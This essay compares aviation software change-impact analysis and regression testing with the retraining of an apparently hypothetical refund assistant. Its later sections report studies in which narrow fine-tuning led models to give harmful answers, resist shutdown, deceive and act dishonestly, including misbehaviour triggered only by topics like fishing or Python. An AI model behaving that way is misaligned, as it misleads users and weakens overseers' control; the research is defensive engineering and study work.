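The existing rules would cover some of this. Regulation 156 counts a change of configuration parameters as part of a software update, and a new system prompt is similar to such a change. A note about a customer in the assistant's memory is different, because the assistant writes it during use and nobody issues an update. The note is more like the seat position a car stores for its driver, although it can also affect decisions such as refunds.

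A carmaker can keep the same R79SWIN when it repairs the fault log, because it can explain why the repair doesn't affect steering. The refund company can rarely be that sure what an edit to the prompt will affect. It would do better to issue a new release number whenever anything in the table except the memory changes. It can record the memory by saving the notes with the release number each time the assistant makes a refund decision.

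These records need little storage. At two bytes per weight, an adapter of 20 million weights takes up 40 megabytes, so a year's 52 adapters need about 2 gigabytes. Even a system that changed every minute would add only 10,080 entries a week to a register of hashes. A modest computer can record every version, even when updates come so fast that it is hard to examine each one.

Rebuilding an old version is harder. With the same source code and compiler, an aircraft developer expects to get the same program back, but retraining a model with the same data and settings may give slightly different weights. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the result. In common 32-bit arithmetic, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. Processors working in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order on each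 run. Engineers can force a fixed order, which usually slows training, but it is simpler to store every adapter and treat the stored copy as the baseline.

A customer may ask the company to delete a conversation that became one of the 5,000 corrections in the training data, a problem that doesn't arise with source code. Once the company deletes it, nobody can reproduce the training run exactly. If the company has recorded a separate hash for each correction, it can at least show that one is missing and the other 4,999 are unchanged.

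### When the provider changes the model without notice

So far the company has kept the main model on its own servers. Suppose instead that it rents the model from a provider and calls it by name over the internet. The provider then replaces the weights behind that name, or stores them at lower precision to save money. The company's adapter is now running on a model it was never trained with, but every entry in the register that the company can check for itself still looks correct.

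An RXSWIN would not help here. It works because the carmaker controls the updates and can compare the installed software with its register. The refund company can't hash the model's weights because it doesn't have them. It has only the model's name and the provider's assurance about which version is running. The carmaker's register would fail in the same way if a parts supplier could change the steering software in cars on the road without telling the carmaker.

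The company can often detect a change from outside by sending the same test conversations every night and comparing the decisions, but this is a poor way to identify which version is running. If a change affects 2% of decisions at random, 200 test conversations have a 98% chance of including at least one with a different decision (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). If it affects one decision in a thousand, the chance falls to 18%. The calculation also assumes that an unchanged model always decides a given case the same way, but many hosted models vary a little from run to run.

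A proper record is possible only if the provider gives each version a fixed name, promises never to change the model behind that name, and announces when it will withdraw the version. An authority that wanted to approve the assistant would probably have to audit the provider as well, because nobody outside the provider can otherwise confirm that it kept its promise. If the provider refuses to cooperate, the company can still use the model, but it shouldn't claim to know which version it is running.

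### When every copy learns separately

Now suppose the company serves 300 shops and gives each its own adapter, retrained weekly on that shop's corrections. The company will produce 15,600 adapters a year, which take up about 624 gigabytes, so storage is still no obstacle. It can also look up in its register which adapter any shop used on any day. But after the first week there are 300 different hashes, and none of them matches the hash of the adapter the company originally tested.

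Giving all 300 the same release number would be worse than giving them none, because it would suggest that a test of one applied to the others. Giving each its own number would keep the record accurate, but an authority would have no single version to approve.

If the adapters learn continuously, even recording which version is running becomes difficult. Saving all 300 once a minute would take about 17 terabytes a day. The company could instead save each shop's starting adapter and a log of everything it learned from, then replay the log after an incident. But a replay produces the right weights only if the arithmetic gives identical results each time, so the company would have to use the slower, fixed order of calculation from the start.

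All the copies still share the adapter they started from, the training program and any limits written in ordinary code. An authority could record those as the baseline and approve them, but it would then be approving the process that changes the copies and whatever versions that process produced.

Per-user memory creates a mild form of the same problem even when everyone has the same adapter. With 100,000 customers, the assistant works from up to 100,000 different sets of notes, and a note such as "was promised a refund last time" could easily change a decision. The company can't test them all, but it can let the assistant use the notes for greetings and delivery preferences and run the refund decision as a separate step without access to them.

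## Working out what a change affects

Once the refund company knows which adapter is running and which one will replace it, it has to work out what the difference between them might affect. Aircraft developers do this with a change impact analysis, which they also use to decide what to verify again. Without one, they would have to repeat every test after every change or guess which tests to repeat. Guessing is dangerous, and Kokaly et al. (2017), who propose a way of tracing changes through safety arguments, note that the safety researcher Leveson lists inadequate impact analysis among the causes of past accidents.

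Carmakers have to do something similar under Regulation 156, but the aviation documents describe the method in much more detail, so they make the better comparison for AI.

### How aircraft developers trace a change

Section 12.1 of DO-178C covers software that a developer reuses from earlier work, including software it modifies. The basic rule is that the developer reverifies everything it changed and everything those changes affect. According to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's engineers, the passage on modifications is unchanged from the previous edition, DO-178B.

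In its circular on DO-178C, the FAA asks the developer to do the verification that the analysis shows is needed and to summarise the results of the analysis in the certification plan or the final software summary. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) sets out the same procedure for Europe. A companion circular, the FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017), gives more detail, but its advice isn't binding.

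In an invented example, an aircraft's display computer smooths eight values, including vertical speed (how fast the aircraft climbs or descends). Each value arrives 20 times a second, and the display shows the average of the last 20 readings, which cover one second. Pilots complain that the vertical speed jumps about in turbulence, so the developer wants to average the last 100 readings, which cover five seconds.

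The developer first names the baseline, say release 6 of the display software, which the FAA has approved. This prevents an engineer from comparing the new version with an unreleased 6.1 that already contains some other change, which would leave that other change unanalysed.

Next, the developer lists what the update will change. The FAA suggests describing the problem reports that the update corrects and listing any functions that it adds or activates. This update corrects one reported problem, the jumpy figure, and adds no functions. DO-178C also calls for developers to evaluate known, unresolved problems in the software they carry over. This matters because a change can make an old fault worse. For example, the filter might fail to clear its stored readings when a sensor briefly drops out. With one second of history, the pilots would see a wrong average for up to a second after the sensor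 recovers, and increasing the history to five seconds could extend that to five seconds.

The engineers then trace the change through the project's records. Under DO-178C, developers keep trace data, which links each requirement to its design, code and tests in both directions. The requirement about vertical speed leads to the filter routine and, say, 12 tests. The filter routine leads back to seven more requirements, because it also smooths the other seven values. The engineer fixing vertical speed may not have thought about those.

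The harder task is finding unchanged parts of the system that will still behave differently. Suppose a separate program sounds an alert when the smoothed descent rate passes 3,000 feet per minute, and the aircraft abruptly goes from level flight to descending at 4,000. The average passes 3,000 once three quarters of its readings come from the descent, which takes 0.75 seconds with the old filter and 3.75 with the new one. The aircraft loses another 200 feet in the extra three seconds, even though the alert program hasn't changed.

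AIA, the US aerospace industry's association, calls the parts that a change affects "affected areas" in its *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity Change Impact Assessment and Affected areas Recommendations Report* (2022). The report treats finding these areas as a standard step, but it found that guidance on security changes did not yet follow the same pattern.

Program code is only part of what can change. The FAA's best practices cover eight areas:

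- the software level
- the environment in which people develop or verify the software
- the software processes
- the tools
- the processor and other hardware
- configuration data, especially where it turns functions on or off
- interfaces, inputs and outputs
- requirements, design, architecture and code, including the parts that the change affects without modifying them

A new compiler may produce a different program from the same source code. A new processor can also cause problems in software that worked on the old one, so DO-178C calls for developers to rerun at least some tests of hardware and software together after a processor change.

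Finally, the developer decides what to verify again. FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2017), an older order to the agency's certification staff, explained how much verification to do for each part of a legacy system (one approved under an earlier edition of the standard). In the example, the developer would verify the changed filter as thoroughly as its software level requires. The alert program is affected but unchanged, so the developer might not have to measure again whether the tests reach all of its internal code. The developer should still retest the alert's connections to other parts and check that it meets its requirements. A page for tuning the radio, which the change doesn't affect, can keep its original approval.

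### The ten analyses

In 2003, Chapter 11 of the same order gave the FAA's most detailed instructions on impact analysis and listed ten separate analyses. The agency had already issued a notice on the subject, *Guidelines for the Oversight of Software Change Impact Analyses* (2000).

That chapter is no longer in force. A new edition of the order, FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), replaced the old one on 29 March 2018 and left out chapters 5 to 16. The FAA said it had either covered those topics in its two circulars or removed them. The circulars keep the general method but not the list of ten or its percentages. A developer therefore can't cite the list or the percentages as current FAA policy, but they remain a good checklist.

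| Analysis | What it catches |
|---|---|
| Traceability | Requirements, code and tests that the change reaches, such as those for the other seven displayed values |
| Memory margin | A program that could run out of memory |
| Timing margin | A task that might not finish before its deadline |
| Data flow | A part that now receives different data, such as the descent alert |
| Control flow | Parts that now run in a different order, or no longer run |
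| Input/output | An overloaded connection, or a message that other equipment can't read |
| Development environment | A new compiler or setting that alters the finished program |
| Operational characteristics | New limits, filter settings or fault handling that work badly in use |
| Certification maintenance requirements | Scheduled maintenance tasks that the change adds or alters |
| Partitioning | A weakness in the barriers between one program and another |

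For traceability, engineers examine the requirements and design, then the code, then the tests, to decide which to repeat and which new ones to write. The FAA warned that this list was incomplete. It also accepted a shorter, less formal analysis for simple software whose failure would do little harm.

### What the warning signs trigger

The FAA gave examples of results that could mean an adverse effect on safety. Four of them have numbers:

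- less than 5% of memory remains free
- less than 10% of the available time remains, or the margin is unpredictable
- less than 5% of input or output capacity remains, for instance on a data connection
- the developer has to redo more than 50% of the coverage analysis for the connections between parts, which checks whether the tests exercised them

Suppose the display computer has 64,000 bytes of memory and must finish its work every 50 milliseconds. Its software has 40 parts with 200 connections between them.

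| Measure | Old filter | New filter | Warning sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free memory | 12% (7,680 bytes) | 4% (2,560 bytes) | Yes, below 5% |
| Spare time | 18% (9 ms) | 9% (4.5 ms) | Yes, below 10% |
| Coverage analysis to redo | | 30% (60 connections) | No, below 50% |

The memory then stores 80 more readings for each of eight values. At 8 bytes per reading, they take up 80 × 8 × 8 = 5,120 bytes, or 8% of the total.

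Neither warning forbids the change. Because of the 4% figure, the developer has to show that memory won't run out in the worst case, perhaps by running the display for a long time with every page in use and every sensor sending data. The 9% figure means the developer needs a similar test of the slowest possible cycle. Both warnings make it harder to argue that the change belongs in the "minor" class, which needs less attention from the FAA. The 30% figure doesn't trigger a warning, but the developer still has to redo the analysis for those 60 connections.

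A good programmer could make both warnings disappear. Storing each reading in 4 bytes instead of 8 would leave 9% of memory free. If the program kept a running total, adding the newest reading and subtracting the oldest, averaging 100 readings would take about as long as averaging 20. The memory and running-time figures would then look fine, but the descent alert would still be three seconds late.

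For that reason, the warning signs without numbers are probably more important here. They include changes to alerts, changes to displayed information that pilots use for flight decisions, and extra work for the pilots. The new filter triggers at least the first two. The FAA also listed any change to a part that supplies a safety-related function, which applies here because the filter feeds data to the alert.

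The percentages are rough, and the FAA offered them as examples. A drop in free memory from 40% to 6% sets off no warning, while a drop from 5.5% to 4.5% does. The FAA was firm that counting lines of code cannot determine whether a change is minor. In the simplest version of this example, the developer changes a single number in the program, from 20 to 100.

### Why it works for ordinary software

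The analysis saves work only if the engineers can safely ignore most of the program. This depends on three assumptions.

The first is that requirements trace to code. If a programmer added a feature to the filter without recording a requirement for it, engineers won't find that feature through the trace data, and no test will check it after the change.

The second is that parts of the program interact through known interfaces. A program with 40 parts has 780 possible pairs (40 × 39 ÷ 2), far too many to study for every update. If the design lists every connection, the engineers can start at the filter and follow only the connections that lead from it.

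DO-178C distinguishes two kinds of connection, which *A Non-Intrusive Approach for Measuring Data and Control Coupling b/w Software Components* (2024) defines. In data coupling, one part depends on data that other parts can also control, as the alert depends on the filter's average. In control coupling, one part influences how another runs, for instance by starting or skipping it. DO-178B required developers to confirm these couplings, while DO-178C requires them to show that their tests exercised them.

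The FAA treats the two as separate analyses, both necessary, and points out that they rely on designers specifying the interfaces. If the alert program reads the filter's memory through an undocumented shortcut, an engineer who follows the design documents will miss it.

The third assumption is that partitions work. A partition is a barrier that gives a program its own share of memory and processor time, so that a fault in another program can't use up or overwrite them. If a sound partition separates the display from the cabin lighting, a memory leak in the lighting program can't crash the display. Engineers can then leave the display out of their analysis of a lighting update, apart from any data the two exchange. If the update changes the partition, they have to reconsider every program it protects.

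These assumptions often fail slightly in practice, and some of the analysis is meant to catch those failures. But an engineer can at least read the code and look for the missing connection.

### Why retraining spreads further

A tiny model shows what happens to these assumptions when training makes the change. Suppose the refund assistant had only three weights: 0.2 for a late parcel, 0.5 for an angry customer and 0.3 for a damaged item. It adds the weights that apply to a request and pays a refund if the total is at least 0.9.

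An angry customer with a late parcel scores 0.7 and gets no refund. A reviewer marks this as a mistake, and the training program adds 0.2 to each weight that the request used. "Late" rises to 0.4 and "angry" to 0.7, so the same request now scores 1.1 and gets a refund. But an angry customer with a damaged item, who used to score 0.8, now scores 1.0 and gets a refund too, although nobody corrected a decision about damaged items.

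In general, if *a* and *b* are the lists of features in two requests, with 1 for each feature present and 0 for each one absent, a correction to request *a* changes the score of request *b* by

step size × (*a* · *b*)

where *a* · *b* is the number of features they share. The change is zero only if they share none. Here the step size is 0.2 and the two requests share one feature, so the score rises by 0.2.

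A real adapter behaves similarly, at least for small training steps. How far a correction to one request shifts the answer to another depends on how much the two answers rely on the same weights, and in the same direction. In the tiny model, an engineer could predict the side effect because one weight is labeled "angry". The adapter has 20 million unlabeled weights, and the assistant uses practically all of them for every word it writes. Experiments on retrained models have found side effects on subjects far from that of the training data.

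The requirement "refund damaged items within 30 days" doesn't trace to a particular group of weights in the adapter. The adapter also has no list of internal interfaces, and no partition between what it has learned about parcels and what it has learned about damage.

### The ten headings for a weekly adapter

| Analysis | Can the company do it? | For the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | With a substitute | Link each requirement to test conversations, since it can't link requirements to weights |
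| Memory margin | Yes | The adapter always takes up 40 megabytes, and the company can measure the extra memory that long conversations need |
| Timing margin | Yes | Measure the time for a complete reply, because replies may get longer |
| Data flow | With a substitute | Compare what the old and new versions send to each tool for the same request |
| Control flow | With a substitute | Compare which tools the two versions call, and in what order |
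| Input/output | Yes | Check the format of each call and the load on the order system |
| Development environment | Yes | Compare the training code, settings and main model with last week's record |
| Operational characteristics | With a substitute | Read the limits in ordinary code, and measure learned habits such as when to hand over to a human |
| Certification maintenance requirements | No meaning | The assistant has no certificate that could depend on scheduled maintenance |
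| Partitioning | Yes around the model, no meaning inside it | Check that the refund limit is still in separate code; the adapter has no internal barriers |

The analyses that carry over easily to AI updates are mostly about the computer, such as whether it has enough memory and time. The company most needs to know about the AI's behaviour, and that is where it needs substitute analyses.

Even the easy ones deserve some care. An update can change the timing margin by making replies longer, even though every adapter is the same size and takes the same time per word. Suppose the assistant writes 40 words a second and the company wants every reply to finish within three seconds. A reply of 100 words takes 2.5 seconds, which leaves a margin of 17%. If this week's corrections lead the assistant to explain more fully and replies grow to 112 words, they take 2.8 seconds and the margin falls to 7%,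 which would count as a warning sign by the FAA's old figure.

In aircraft software, programmers set the control flow, and an engineer can read in the code which part runs next. In the assistant, the model's output determines whether the system looks up the order before paying the refund. Retraining can therefore change the sequence of events in the whole system even if every tool stays the same. The company can prevent this for refunds by making the refund program reject any request that doesn't come with a completed order lookup. Ordinary code then controls that step, and the company can analyse it in the usual way.

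The company can list every change to the development environment, but it can tell little from that list about the effects. DO-178C deals with a similar problem in programs that generate source code automatically. If a developer switches to a different generator or changes its options, the generated code may change, so the developer has to analyse the impact. A training program is also a kind of generator, and its main input, the 5,000 corrections, is new every week.

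The adapter also affects the main model, which is less obvious because the main model's weights are frozen. The adapter alters the numbers that pass from one layer of the model to the next, so the later layers do the same arithmetic as before on numbers that they may never have received in testing. In aviation terms, the main model is unchanged but affected, like the descent alert, so the company can't assume that old tests of it still apply.

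In its old order, the FAA allowed evidence from an earlier approval to be reused only if the material was unchanged, the range and type of inputs were equivalent, the software ran on the same kind of computer, and it did the same job. The frozen main model meets the first condition and probably the last two, but it is hard to show that its inputs are equivalent.

Because any learned behaviour might have changed, the company would have to redo 100% of the coverage analysis every week. That would exceed the FAA's 50% figure whether the corrections concerned a single spelling mistake or the whole returns policy, so the figure couldn't help the company tell a risky update from a harmless one.

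Measuring how far the weights moved doesn't help much either, for the same reason the FAA rejected counting lines of code. If a request scores 0.899 in the tiny model, raising the score by 0.001 is enough to turn a refusal into a refund. A much larger change in score may make no difference to a request that starts at 0.2.

### Substitutes for tracing

The most practical substitute is to run the old and new versions on the same saved requests and compare their decisions. Suppose the company has 10,000 requests on file, and this week's adapter changes the decision on 180 of them. Reviewers can read those 180 cases in a morning. They find that 150 concern late parcels, the subject of the corrections, and the other 30 concern damaged items and duplicate payments. Those 30 are the closest thing the company has to a list of affected areas.

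The company should compare individual decisions, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the totals. If 100 requests changed from refusal to refund and 80 changed the other way, the overall refund rate would rise by only 0.2 percentage points, even though 180 decisions had changed.

The company also needs to know how many decisions change by chance. Retraining isn't exactly repeatable, so two runs on identical corrections may produce different decisions in borderline cases. If two such runs disagree on 25 of the 10,000 requests, many of the 30 unexpected changes may be unrelated to the corrections. They still matter to the customers concerned, but the company would look for their cause in the training procedure instead of the corrections.

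An aircraft developer studies the change first and uses the result to choose the tests, whereas the refund company has to run the tests to find out what changed. Studying the change can also reveal a problem that no existing test covers, such as the late alert. The refund company can't learn anything from its comparison about kinds of requests that are missing from its file of saved requests.

After finding a surprising decision, the company can try to trace its cause. The direct way is to sort the corrections into, say, five topics and train five more adapters, each leaving out one topic. If the odd refunds for damaged items disappear when the late-parcel corrections are left out, those corrections are the likely cause. This takes five extra training runs, which is practical for a small adapter. The company can instead estimate mathematically how much each training example influenced a given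 answer. This avoids the retraining, but the estimates are approximate and can point to the wrong examples.

Tracing can also start from the company's safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the assistant is acceptably safe for a stated use. Kokaly et al. developed a method that follows a change through a safety case and marks the claims it affects. They designed it to catch every affected claim, though it sometimes also marks claims that are fine.

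That seems worthwhile for a braking system, because a few unnecessary checks do less harm than one missed fault. For the refund assistant, a method that misses nothing would have to mark every claim that depends on what the adapter has learned, every week. It could leave a claim such as "no refund exceeds $50" unmarked if ordinary code enforces the limit. The company can therefore shorten its weekly analysis by basing as much of the argument as possible on ordinary code, even if the model is very good at following the rule.

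The company could also try to rebuild a partition by training two adapters, one for delivery questions and one for refunds, with an ordinary program choosing between them. When the company retrains the delivery adapter, the refund adapter stays bit-for-bit identical. If the program is also unchanged and still sends the refund adapter the same kinds of request, the company has a fair argument for keeping last week's refund test results.

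How well this works depends on whether the subjects can be separated. A customer who writes "my parcel is three weeks late and I want my money back" is asking about both delivery and refunds, and messages like that probably lead to a large share of refunds.

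## Testing again when any behaviour may have changed

The impact analysis for the aircraft display leads to a fairly short list of tests to repeat, but for the refund assistant the company could have to repeat every test it has, every week.

Developers repeat regression tests after a change to check that what worked before still works. NASA requires its software managers to run these tests, which must show that a change has not introduced defects into software already tested or integrated, or created a security vulnerability.

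### How aviation keeps retesting small

Running every test again is usually too expensive, even for moderately complex systems, so developers pick a subset. NASA calls picking the right one "an art and not a science". One approach it describes is to run the fewest tests that execute every changed statement and include at least one test for each modified block. A single test could be enough for the vertical-speed filter, where a programmer changed a 20 to a 100. The filter would pass that test even though the descent alert would be three seconds late.

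To catch such effects, aircraft developers also retest the affected parts, such as the alert. The FAA's old order on software approval listed eight levels of regression testing, from tests of a single module to ground and flight tests of the whole aircraft. Developers chose among them according to the software level. For the new filter, a module test would check that it computes the average correctly, and an integration test would show the delay in the alert. A bench test on the real computer would check that the filter fits within the limited memory. Pilots might then try the display in a simulator, and perhaps in real turbulence.

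The developer saves work by not retesting software that the FAA's impact analyses show to be unaffected. If a display has 900 tests and the analysis identifies 140 to rerun, the developer can skip the other 760.

DO-178C also requires developers to measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code their tests exercise. The online guide *DO-178C*, named after the standard, lists three measures, and how many apply depends on the software level. Suppose the descent alert sounds if the aircraft is descending too fast and is either below 10,000 feet or has its landing gear down.

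| Measure | What the tests must do | Levels | Fewest tests for the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Run every statement | A, B, C | 1 |
| Decision coverage | Make every decision come out both ways | A, B | 2 |
| Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | Also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself | A | 4 |

One test that sounds the alert runs every statement. Adding a second test, in which the alert stays silent, covers both outcomes. For MC/DC, the developer needs pairs of tests that differ in one condition and give different results. Four tests provide these pairs for all three conditions, whereas trying every combination would take eight. Full coverage doesn't prove that the code is right, but anything less leaves some code or an outcome untested.

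These measures are almost useless for a trained model. The program that runs the adapter consists mostly of multiplications and additions, with few decisions, so a single test conversation runs nearly every statement and uses practically all of the 20 million weights. After one conversation about a late parcel, the company would have close to full statement coverage but would not know how the model handles questions about damaged items.

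### How far one round of training can reach

The best-known evidence that narrow training can have broad effects comes from Jan Betley and colleagues, whose paper appeared in *Nature* in January 2026 after a first version in 2025. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 artificial programming tasks with insecure solutions. According to the publisher's summary, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers, such as suggesting that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. The original model gave none. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

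The content of the data seems to matter more than the act of training. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that models Betley's group trained on secure code did not show the effect. It also describes one proposed explanation for the effect, which is that a general tendency to misbehave may fit the training examples more easily and more stably than a tendency to misbehave only when writing code.

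The 20% figure probably overstates the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the group picked those eight questions afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions it had chosen in advance, the rate was 6%, which is still high for training that concerned only code.

Ordinary-looking data is a more relevant case, because a refund company would never train its assistant on deliberately bad examples. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built an automated search for such data in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. The search wrote or selected sets of about 150 examples, trained an adapter for a small model on each set, and checked for eight unrelated behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. It found 6,575 sets that made their target behaviour more common. One set contained everyday questions that had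 nothing to do with distress, but the model trained on it responded to criticism with repeated apologies. A customer-service company could easily produce a similar set by accident.

Ye and colleagues also trained five other models on the same data, and 72% of the sets produced the effect in all five. But the team was looking for side effects, so the refund company can't use the team's count to estimate how often they arise by chance. The behaviours often remained fairly rare even after training, and some effects disappeared when the team trained on the same data again. A company that retrains an adapter after testing it therefore has to test the new one too.

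Models also differ a great deal in how easily they pick up bad behaviour. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They then put 3,202 test items to the models, covering eight kinds of misbehaviour and leaving out items from the subject of the training. Their score is the share of the remaining room for misbehaviour that training used up:

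(rate after training − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model misbehaves every time. The averages ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers scored close to zero, which is reassuring for a company whose corrections are sound.

Schreiber and Goldstein are more sceptical that the problem is common. They trained each of 12 open models on insecure code twice, with different random seeds, and only two models showed the effect both times. Both had more than 200 billion weights. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, and their most susceptible model had about 14 billion weights. Their result only partly conflicts with Schreiber and Goldstein's, because they used 12 other datasets besides insecure code and tested for a different set of misbehaviours.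 Insecure code alone may be a fairly weak trigger in smaller models.

The measurements themselves are shaky. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many studies of misalignment need stronger evidence before anyone relies on them for deployment or regulation, partly because their concepts are vague and their datasets fragile. Most of these experiments use another AI model to grade the answers, and the measured rate can change substantially when a different model grades the same answers. If the refund company uses an AI grader, it should therefore also record the grader's version.

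The sceptical results still don't let the company skip tests the way aviation can. They suggest that many updates have no serious side effects, but to skip tests, the company would have to know before testing which behaviours this particular update left unchanged. No existing analysis of weights can establish this the way the FAA's analyses do for code.

### Forgetting, and averages that hide it

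Training can also damage a skill that the model already had, which researchers call forgetting. After its first correction, the three-weight model from the last section had weights of 0.4 for a late parcel, 0.7 for an angry customer and 0.3 for a damaged item, and it gave a refund when the total reached 0.9. Suppose a reviewer now marks the refund for an angry customer with a damaged item as wrong, and training takes 0.2 off both weights, lowering "angry" to 0.5. The score for an angry customer with a late parcel then falls from 1.1 to 0.9. That is just enough for a refund, so the model keeps the earlier lesson, but one more correction that lowers "angry" will erase it.

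Domingues and colleagues measured this kind of loss alongside misbehaviour, testing the models on science questions, arithmetic problems and following instructions. Averaged over the 13 datasets, Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 percentage points and Gemma-3-4B lost 5.9, while the other six models stayed within 1.7 points of their starting scores. These figures come from separate single rounds of training. An assistant that is retrained every week could also lose skills gradually, which matters for deciding who should approve each update.

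An average can improve while part of it gets worse. Qwen3-8B gained 1 point on the three skill tests, but its share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 points. Gemma-4-31B scored only 0.079 for misbehaviour overall but 0.425 for deception. A shift of that size would raise a model's deception rate from 50% of test cases before training to about 71%.

The same thing can happen to a released product. Ye and colleagues report that training data on business skills made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest after deployment, and that this finding led to better training for Opus 4.8. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged the newer model considerably more honest but somewhat worse in adversarial situations and on prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page hijack the model. He thought Anthropic had probably caused this regression by removing training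 on those subjects to avoid the dishonesty.

An update can lower an assistant's overall error rate while making it worse at one kind of request, which even a careful company can miss. Suppose 90% of refund requests are routine and 10% concern damaged items, and the assistant gets 2% of each wrong. After an update, it gets 1% of the routine requests and 8% of the damaged-item requests wrong. The overall error rate falls from 2% to 1.7% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8%), but customers with damaged items face four times as many mistakes. The company should set a separate error limit for each kind of request and reject an adapter that exceeds any of them, even if the overall error rate falls.

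### Attempts to confine or predict the effects

Several methods reduce side effects, and some take little extra effort. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that it usually learned the intended task before it began to misbehave elsewhere. DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of the insecure-coding skill by step 8 of 40, when its other answers were still normal. In five of the seven training runs that produced emergent misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the skill. In the other two, stopping early enough to avoid it would have kept only 75% or 87%. For GPT-4o, whose training they couldn't stop midway, much smaller training steps removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

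This is good evidence that gentler training is safer. But the researchers found the safe stopping points by testing the saved copies for misalignment and comparing them with a model trained on secure code. Early stopping therefore gives the company a better adapter, but the company still has to run all the same tests.

Fixing the training data may also help. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traced odd behaviour in several leading models to accidental patterns in that data. In one experiment, examples of a model rejecting false statements taught it to reject true ones too. Removing some of those examples, or adding examples of it accepting true statements, reduced the problem. If most of this week's corrections change refunds to refusals, the refund company could add past requests in which a refund was right.

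However, adding good data has a serious limitation. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to eight standard questions, each asked 100 times. When the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The harmless recipes had trained the model to behave well except when a prompt was related to fish.

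They found the same pattern with insecure code. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data, GPT-4o misbehaved in fewer than 0.4% of answers to ordinary prompts. When the prompt asked for the answer as Python code, the rate was 22.3%. Training the model on 10,000 examples of good behaviour after the insecure code did not fully remove the problem. These models would have passed a regression test made up of ordinary questions.

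Predicting side effects from the data would be more useful, because the company could aim its tests at them. *From Data to Behavior* (February 2026) proposed this as a research task and said that neither people nor leading AI models could do it effectively. Ye and colleagues reported more success for an AI model, though with different training sets and a different test. They asked 21 machine-learning researchers to read training sets and choose a behaviour that each set would cause. The researchers were right 63% of the time and a leading AI model 86%, compared with 50% for guessing.

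The guessing rate is so high because many sets caused several of the eight behaviours, and any of them counted as correct. When only the behaviour the search had aimed for counted as correct, guessing would have scored 12.5%, the researchers scored 21% and the AI model scored 57%. The researchers and the model chose from a list of eight behaviours, which the refund company wouldn't have. In a harder test without a list, an AI model could name four possible side effects, and it missed completely for 19% of the sets.

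Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal responses to test questions before training could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. A company could also use this to rank its questions and start with those most likely to produce misaligned answers.

Prediction is probably good enough now to suggest extra tests, but it isn't good enough to justify leaving tests out. The company might as well have an AI model read each week's 5,000 corrections and list what could go wrong.

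### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose the company tests a new adapter on *n* requests and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident, the company looks for the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.00. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

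*p* ≈ 3/*n*

With 10,000 clean tests, the company can say the failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. If the assistant handles 100,000 requests a week, that could still mean up to 30 failures a week. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the company needs 30,000 clean tests, or about 47,000 tests if one fails.

Running 30,000 tests at three seconds each takes 25 hours on one machine, or one hour on 25 machines. Judging the results can take much longer. A program needs very little time if it can compare each decision with a known right answer, but a person who spends a minute on each case would need 500 hours.

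The bound also depends on some assumptions:

- The tests are independent. If the company writes 300 requests and rewords each one 100 times, it has 30,000 tests but possibly only 300 independent ones, and the bound rises to 1%.
- The test requests resemble those that customers will send. Dubiński and colleagues' 800 clean answers give a bound of about 0.4% for those eight questions, which was no help on a fishing trip.
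- The grader catches every failure.
- The company releases exactly the version it tested.

The same formula explains why aviation doesn't rely on counting failures. Designers of large aircraft generally have to keep catastrophic failures below about one per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. This is partly why DO-178C calls for evidence about how people wrote and checked the software. There is much less evidence of that kind for a trained model, so its developer has to get more of the evidence from tests.

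For most updates, the company has a more modest aim, which is to find out whether the new version is worse than the old one. Suppose the old adapter gets 1% of requests wrong and the company wants to notice a rise to 2%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching a real rise. The normal distribution turns those two choices into 1.645 and 0.842. With a separate random sample for each version, the number of requests needed per version is

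*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 1,800

Smaller changes take far more requests to detect, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.1% takes about 128,000 requests per version.

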